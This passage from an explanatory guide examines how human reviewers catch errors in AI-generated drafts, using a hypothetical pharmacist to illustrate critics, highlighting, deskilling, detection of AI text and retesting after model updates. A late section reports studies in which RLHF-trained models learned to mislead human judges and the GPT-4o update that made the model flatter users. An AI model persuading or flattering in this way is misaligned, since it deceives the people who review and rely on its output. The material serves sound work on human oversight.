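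| Type of error | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 21% | 27% | 47% |
| Numbers | 79% | 91% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 55% | 71% | 74% |
| Other | 58% | 56% | 82% |

Claude Code did better on numbers and mathematics, where it could write programs to check the claims. It could also have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical's lead on citations therefore suggests that a critic should be required to look up sources, although using models from three companies may also have helped Skepthical. Skepthical had no such lead on the machine learning papers, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature. For the pharmacist, a critic that must open the patient's record and the current guideline is likely to be more useful than one that only rereads the draft.

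### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting tools mark the parts of an output that are most likely to be wrong. Some run the same question through the model several times and mark claims that change between answers. *SpanUQ* (2026) instead estimates uncertainty from patterns in the model's internal activity. These tools are meant to let a reviewer check a few doubtful claims instead of the whole text.

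*SpanUQ* acknowledges that methods based on consistency leave a false claim unmarked when the model repeats it every time, because the model appears certain of it. *SpanUQ* also warns that users may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Highlighting also can't mark omissions.

Detectors that compare a text with reference material can also miss errors. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested one on 10,066 passages that people had labelled as false or unsupported, and it marked at least part of 74.9 per cent of them. A language model later attributed 64 per cent of the complete misses to mistakes in the labels. If the model was right, the detector marked at least part of roughly 89 per cent of the real errors. The real errors it missed completely included overgeneralisations, unsupported details and claims attributed to the wrong source. When the detector marked too little of a passage, its highlight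 was on average 31 words shorter than the passage. A reviewer who checks every highlighted word may therefore still miss the false part.

Experiments with users give little reason to expect these tools to improve judgement. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three methods, which were highlighting uncertain words, adding a disclaimer, and giving advice that implied an answer without stating it. According to a review of such experiments by Blanchard and colleagues, 400 people used the advice to solve logic problems and estimate quantities in images. Each method reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some conditions, but the methods generally didn't help people both rely on the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

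Highlights can also make people less suspicious. *HoT* (2025) used them to link steps in a model's reasoning to the facts in the question that supported them. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions. The highlights made checking faster but tended to make students believe an answer was accurate. Reviewers therefore need to know whether a highlight marks support, as these did, or doubt.

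Suppose a tool marks something in 50 of the pharmacist's 100 flawed drafts and 190 of the 1,900 sound ones. If her unease is unrelated to the marks, her results depend on how she treats the unmarked drafts:

| What she checks | Flawed drafts | Sound drafts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that worry her, without the tool | 60 | 285 | 1.3 |
| Marked drafts and any others that worry her | 80 | 447 | 1.6 |
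| Only marked drafts | 50 | 190 | 1.3 |

When the reviewer uses the tool alongside her own judgement, she catches 20 more errors and is better at telling flawed drafts from sound ones, but she also makes 162 extra checks on sound drafts. If she assumes unmarked drafts are sound, she catches ten fewer errors than she did without the tool. A department can test for this problem by planting errors in passages the tool leaves unmarked and checking whether reviewers miss more of them with highlighting on.

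### Explanations, sources and visible inconsistencies

Explanations and sources give a reviewer more to check, but they can also make an answer look better supported than it is. In the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing an AI answer. The researchers varied whether the answer was right and whether an explanation or links to sources came with it. Treating each rejection of an answer as a sign of suspicion gives these results, with d′ calculated here from the published averages:

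| Shown with the answer | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.2 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.2 |
| Both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.1 |

Explanations mostly made people less suspicious of both right and wrong answers. Sources made them reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, but the improvement was modest, and people with sources still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Scores were low partly because difficult questions were chosen.

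Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who saw links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway. The experiment used real and mostly accurate links, so it can't show what happens when a source is invented or doesn't support the claim.

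An explanation can expose an error by contradicting the answer. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation was inconsistent, but still only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The researchers suggest using software to find and highlight inconsistencies.

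Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict may work better than showing them a full argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to decide whether a chatbot's sentences were accurate. An AI fact-checker could show them search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The main comparison used the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about.

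People were right 69.3 per cent of the time without help and 73.3 per cent of the time when shown only search results and quotations. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI's verdict, which they couldn't see, was right, and didn't reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to 86 per cent on sentences the AI had judged correctly but lowered it below the unaided level on sentences the AI had misjudged, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

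A tool for legal review produced a similar benefit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites passages in court files. Reviewers used it to check whether a claim met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Accuracy rose by 6 per cent and review time fell by more than 25 per cent. Reviewers' findings were more often correct, and there was no evidence that they missed more, so the gain didn't come only from a change in how readily they objected.

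### Warnings and lists of likely errors

General warnings are the easiest aid to provide, but Blanchard and colleagues found that they had weak and mixed effects. In one experiment, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, attempts to discredit AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked general warnings and preferred guidance to check the results.

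More specific warnings look more promising. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, people caught more errors in three kinds of task after reading where an AI system tended to fail. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts evaluated answers to questions about scholarly papers. They rarely noticed invented citation details on their own, and one did so only because the mistake was in the expert's own name. In a later round, when they had a list of error types, five experts found such details. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and a list may not help with errors that aren't on it.

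Researchers also know little about the feelings these tools produce. Blanchard and colleagues classify all 18 experiments in their table as examining whether people relied on the AI, but only six as examining whether people checked its answers and two as examining whether they were sceptical. If people rely less on an AI system after a warning, they may have felt uneasy about particular answers or just decided to ignore more of them.

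### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

Some interfaces make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in 2021 with people making decisions about nutrition, and Jain and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the designs can reduce over-reliance on AI. But a test of these designs also has to measure how often they make people reject good advice.

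In *EduPanel*, experts rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI judge's. When the AI's rating contained a planted error, they revised 21 per cent of 312 ratings, but only 17 per cent of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, went in the wrong direction. When the AI was right, they revised 17 per cent of 960 ratings. People who have already made up their minds may resist an AI's correct ratings as well as its errors, although many of their original ratings may have needed no change.

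Another option is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people who don't see its verdict. In Jain and colleagues' full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent when people decided only the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, and to 91.3 per cent when they also saw its search results and quotations. This worked because people were more accurate than the AI on those sentences. It wouldn't help with errors the AI was confident about, because nobody would review them.

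The pharmacist can combine her own judgement with a critic's by scoring her unease and noting any error she can name before she reads its objections. The critic then can't affect her score, and she can see which errors each of them catches. She also gets quick feedback on every draft, as long as she checks each objection against a source.

### Whether reviewers keep their skill

A reviewer who works better with a tool may not have learned anything from it. When Jain and colleagues retested their pool of raters after practice, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent on the full set. On the difficult sentences, search results and quotations no longer clearly helped, and the display that included the AI's verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were without help. The raters had practised both with and without the tool, so the study can't establish whether the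 tool had taught them anything.

The best evidence on what happens when a tool is removed comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible polyps on the screen during an examination. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of such a system. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

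| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the system. Their overall detection rate was still higher afterwards than before, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Before AI, three doctors had detection rates below the group's average. They did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The experienced doctors showed no clear change. The study therefore found neither lasting improvement nor loss of skill, though it was too small to rule out a modest change.

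The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more worrying Polish study, in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors had carried out without AI. The doctors found adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The researchers didn't assign the use of AI at random, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

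The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different kinds of polyp and the plausible range for the change among experienced Norwegian doctors overlaps with the range for the Polish doctors. Neither study tested people who review text. A department can check whether its own reviewers have become worse at finding errors without the tool by turning it off for a random selection of test drafts and comparing their hit and false-alarm rates with those from before the tool was introduced. Reliably detecting a fall in the hit rate from 60 to 45 per cent would take about 170 seeded drafts in each period.

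### Choosing and testing a tool

Each tool needs a test for the errors it is likely to leave unnoticed. All the tests below should include sound drafts and compare the same reviewers, or randomly chosen groups, with and without the tool.

| Tool | What it helps reviewers find | What reviewers may still miss | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI critic | Contradictions, faulty calculations and, if it must look up sources, false citations | Errors that come from false beliefs it shares with the author model | Use errors the author model has really made, and count false objections |
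| Highlighting | Claims about which the model is uncertain | Confident errors, omissions and anything else left unmarked | Plant errors in unmarked passages |
| Explanations | Reasoning that contradicts the answer | Errors with a consistent, convincing explanation | Compare how often reviewers reject right and wrong answers |
| Sources and quotations | Claims that conflict with the evidence | Sources that are real but don't support the claim | Plant such sources and record whether reviewers open them |
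| List of likely errors | The types on the list | Other types | Plant a type that isn't on the list |
| Judgement first | Errors the reviewer senses before the AI can influence her | Errors the AI finds but she dismisses | Vary the order at random, and count good and bad changes of mind |

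## Retesting reviewers when the model changes

A reviewer's test results apply only to the model that wrote the test drafts. Suppose the pharmacist has learned, perhaps without knowing it, that the system's wrong dosing intervals usually appear in paragraphs that cite no guideline. If the supplier then switches to a model that cites a guideline in every paragraph but still gets some intervals wrong, she can no longer rely on missing citations to spot the errors. The new model may also make errors of a kind she has never seen.

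One study followed the same people from model to model, though they were judging who had written a text, not whether it was correct.

### People who can recognise AI writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked readers to say whether a person or an AI system had written each of 300 English non-fiction articles, in five rounds of 60. Half the articles in each round came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and a language model had written the rest from the same titles and subtitles. Readers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced them and explained their choice. Nobody told them which answers were right.

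Four of the first five readers either never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They detected 57 per cent of the AI articles but also mistook about 52 per cent of the human ones for AI, so they were close to guessing. Their average confidence was still 4.03.

The fifth reader edited AI text every day and made almost no mistakes, so the researchers looked for more people with that background. They gave ten frequent users a trial of five hard articles. Five passed, and four of those then judged at least 54 of the first 60 articles correctly.

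These four and the original reader became the study's five experts. In the first round, they detected 93 per cent of the AI articles and mistook 3 per cent of the human ones for AI. Their average confidence was 4.39, not much higher than that of the people who were guessing. Over all 300 articles, the experts' majority vote was wrong once.

Few professionals are good at telling AI text from human text. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of AI texts and 64 per cent of human ones.

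### Whether the experts had learned without feedback

The experts' success seems to challenge Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition needs practice with clear feedback. It also seems to conflict with the Czech experiment, in which only the readers who saw the answers improved.

However, the experts may have had plenty of feedback before the study began. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows that ChatGPT wrote it, so every draft is a labeled example of AI writing. Russell and colleagues didn't investigate how the experts had learned, but this explanation would fit their finding that one of the four readers whose accuracy was close to chance used chatbots daily, though not for writing.

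The researchers also chose the experts by testing them. Six of the ten frequent users they recruited failed to qualify, so frequent use is not enough. The study shows that some people have this skill without formal training, and Russell and colleagues expect feedback would make even these experts better.

The pharmacist knows the source of every draft but seldom learns whether it was correct, so after years of reading she could know the system's style without knowing its errors. The experts weren't looking for errors, and only 7 per cent of their explanations mentioned factual accuracy.

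### How one expert stopped detecting AI text

The experts' individual results varied much more than their majority vote did. The table shows the percentage of AI articles each expert detected. In the third and fifth rounds, the researchers also disguised the AI text.

| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, disguised | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
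| 2 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 86.7 | 100 | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

Expert 3 detected at least 26 of the 30 AI articles in each of the first three rounds. The expert then detected five of the 30 written by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none in the last round. They had come to treat contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author. But o1-pro often used contractions and colloquial language, so those signs were now misleading.

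Expert 3 mistook none of the human articles for AI output in the o1-pro round and one in the last round, so anyone who counted only false alarms would have wrongly concluded that this expert was an excellent reviewer.

Expert 2 had a milder problem with Claude, which this expert had never used. Expert 2 relied heavily on words that AI overuses, but didn't know which ones Claude used most. This expert's detection rate fell to 80 per cent, and the share of human articles mistaken for AI rose from zero to 30 per cent. Three other experts who had never used Claude each missed at most one of its articles. Expert 4, who looked at how an article flowed and how specific its details were, caught every AI article in the last three rounds.

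Russell and colleagues report confidence only as an average for all five experts, so we can't tell from their results whether Expert 3 felt less sure as the cue failed. The average was between 4.38 and 4.48 in the first three rounds, fell to 4.21 with o1-pro and fell further in the last round, even though four of the five experts were still detecting at least 87 per cent of the AI articles.

All these models date from 2024, and the experts might do better or worse with current ones. Detection software can face the same uncertainty. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), one detector flagged 0.5 per cent of 812 recent news articles that another had labelled human. Newer models with unfamiliar profiles may have written some of them.

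### Better models and worse teams

An update can reduce a model's errors and still leave its users worse off. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a game in which online workers judged 150 objects with an AI adviser. A player who accepted the AI's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A player who didn't trust the verdict could get the correct answer another way but earned nothing.

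The AI was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, some players received an update that raised the AI's accuracy to 85 per cent. These players did better if the update only removed errors, for example by limiting mistakes to small blue squares. If the update introduced new errors, they did worse than players who kept the old AI, because they had to learn the AI's weaknesses again.

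Those players could recover because they saw the result of every choice, but the pharmacist would have to relearn from the few results that reach her. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people may adapt more slowly if they don't understand how an update has changed the model. They may not even look for a change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

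The same thing could happen in the pharmacist's department. Suppose a new model makes only 60 errors in 2,000 drafts instead of 100, but her hit rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent. She misses 42 errors, two more than before.

Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. They retrained simple prediction models on more data for three tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital. Every new model performed better overall, but compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 per cent. Those figures may not apply to language models, but a department can calculate its own by asking both models the same questions and checking the answers.

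Some errors persist when the model changes. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested whether five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 invented names of software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download. All five invented the same 104 names. A programmer who had learned to distrust one of those names could still distrust it after switching to another of the five.

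Other errors may be too irregular to learn. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that the longer models reason, the less consistent their failures are from one attempt to the next, and that larger models are often more inconsistent, though this depends on the experiment. Reviewers could not learn where to expect such errors, though they could still notice one that contradicted the rest of the draft.

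### Training a model on human approval

Developers often train language models partly on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters can mark down only the errors they notice, so training may remove the signs that make an error noticeable without removing the error itself.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long text, after reading the model's choice and its argument. Ten programmers had ten minutes to judge each piece of code. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model on ratings of similar arguments and another on general ratings of chatbots. For code, they used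 simple tests in place of human approval.

| Task and training | Wrong answers people didn't accept, before | After | All judgements that were mistaken, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 59% | 35% | 43% | 59% |
| Questions, general ratings | 53% | 30% | 41% | 48% |
| Code | 70% | 52% | 31% | 46% |

The models' answers were hardly any more accurate after training, yet people approved more of them. After the first kind of training, people were wrong more often than chance. They didn't put in less effort, since reviewers in the question task used the full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. In the question task, reviewers also approved more wrong answers with complete confidence.

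A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. They examined the code for the question task and found that the model usually saw too little of the text during training to work out the right answer, and that the system scoring its arguments saw none of it. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

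Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in the version that used general ratings and switched to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They didn't repeat the human tests or correct the other two versions. They accept that training on approval can give a model an incentive to mislead. Wen's results are therefore good evidence that reviewers do badly when training rewards persuasion without accuracy, but weak evidence that they do so after ordinary training.

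Other studies have similar but less dramatic results. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed two small open models through four stages of training. Accuracy rose substantially, but the models' justifications hardly became more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. After one model was trained on preferences, a score for how well raters could judge some of its wrong arithmetic answers fell from 0.72 to 0.60. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of top-rated answers above 80 per cent, but it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured in a simulated marketplace.

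OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with training that gave some weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger. Formal evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and started to withdraw it within days.

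OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to the testers. Their unease was justified in this case, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

### When to retest

A reviewer's hit rate can halve without her noticing. Suppose an update cuts the pharmacist's hit rate from 60 to 30 per cent, while her false-alarm rate stays at 15 per cent and the share of outputs with errors stays at 5 per cent. She still learns of one in ten of the errors she misses.

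| In 2,000 drafts | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that make her uneasy | 345 | 315 |
| Errors among those drafts | 60 | 30 |
| Errors she misses | 40 | 70 |
| Missed errors she hears about | 4 | 7 |
| Chance of error after unease | 17.4% | 9.5% |
| Chance of error after calm | 2.4% | 4.2% |

She feels uneasy almost as often as before, and three extra complaints could easily be bad luck. What she is most likely to notice is that her checks confirm half as many errors, and she may conclude that the new model is better. The department therefore can't wait for her to sense that something has changed. It should retest her when:

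- the supplier announces a new model or version
- the department changes the system's instructions, the records it can use or the questions it answers
- the number of confirmed errors rises or falls sharply
- an audit of accepted drafts finds a new type of error
- three months have passed since the last test.

The last trigger is there because suppliers don't always announce their updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and it didn't publicise the April 2025 one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Three months is a judgement about cost, not a figure from research.

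### Running the retest

Retesting repeats the earlier test with seeded errors, but the errors have to come from the new model. If the colleague reuses his old set, the pharmacist may score 60 per cent again while missing most of the errors now in her queue.

1. Before the update, he tests her on 40 seeded errors and 100 sound drafts, and keeps some unused drafts of both kinds.
2. After the update, he fully checks a random 200 of the new model's drafts. At an error share of 5 per cent he should find about ten errors, which show him what to plant.
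3. He adds 40 seeded errors based on these, and 100 sound drafts from the new model, to her normal queue.
4. He compares her hit and false-alarm rates with those from the first test.

The second step takes about 33 hours for 200 drafts at 10 minutes each, but several reviewers can use the same results. It also gives a new estimate of the share of drafts that contain errors. Finding errors in 10 of the 200 drafts would put that share between about 3 and 9 per cent.

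Forty errors in each test are enough to reveal a fall as large as the one in the example. Suppose she is uneasy about 24 of the first 40 and 12 of the second. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is:

√(0.6 × 0.4/40 + 0.3 × 0.7/40) ≈ 0.106

The fall is 30 percentage points, though it could be as small as about 9 or as large as about 51. It is very unlikely to be due to chance.

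If the colleague scored 24 the first time, a score of 15 or lower the second time is a bigger fall than chance would usually produce. If her true hit rate is now 30 per cent, she will score 15 or lower almost nine times in ten. If it has fallen only to 45 per cent, she will do so only about one time in five, so she can't conclude from a score above 15 that nothing has changed.

The reviewer may also score low because she is overworked or has grown used to approving drafts, rather than because the model changed. To find out, the colleague can mix in 40 unused errors from the old model. If she still senses about 24 of those, the new errors are probably the problem. If she misses most of them too, the cause is probably her or her working conditions.

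### Responding to the result

The right response depends on which rates have moved:

| Result of the retest | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate down, false alarms steady | The new errors leave weaker or unfamiliar signs | Train her on the new errors and add checks that don't depend on unease |
| Both rates down | She needs more unease before she reports it | Ask her to report weaker doubts, then test again |
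| Hit rate steady, false alarms up | The new model's style bothers her | Show her sound drafts and explain why they are correct |
| Both steady, error share changed | Her skill is the same, but her feelings mean something different | Recalculate the chances of error |

The example falls in the first row. Her d′ has dropped from 1.3 to about 0.5, and a draft that worries her now has a 9.5 per cent chance of being wrong, just below the 10 per cent checking threshold. Checking all 315 such drafts would take 3,150 minutes and save 3,000 minutes. Before the update, checking 345 drafts took 3,450 minutes and saved 6,000.

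She shouldn't stop checking on the basis of that calculation. A score of 12 out of 40 is consistent with a hit rate from 18 to 45 per cent, which would put the chance of an error when she feels uneasy between about 6 and 14 per cent. The retest shows that her unease has lost much of its value, but it doesn't establish whether she is above or below the threshold.

Until she has retrained, the department should keep checking those drafts and audit more of the ones she accepts. It should also require her to look up the details that could do the most harm if wrong, such as dosing intervals, in every draft. If the supplier still offers the old model, the department can return to it in the meantime. After the training, she needs another test on fresh errors from the new model.
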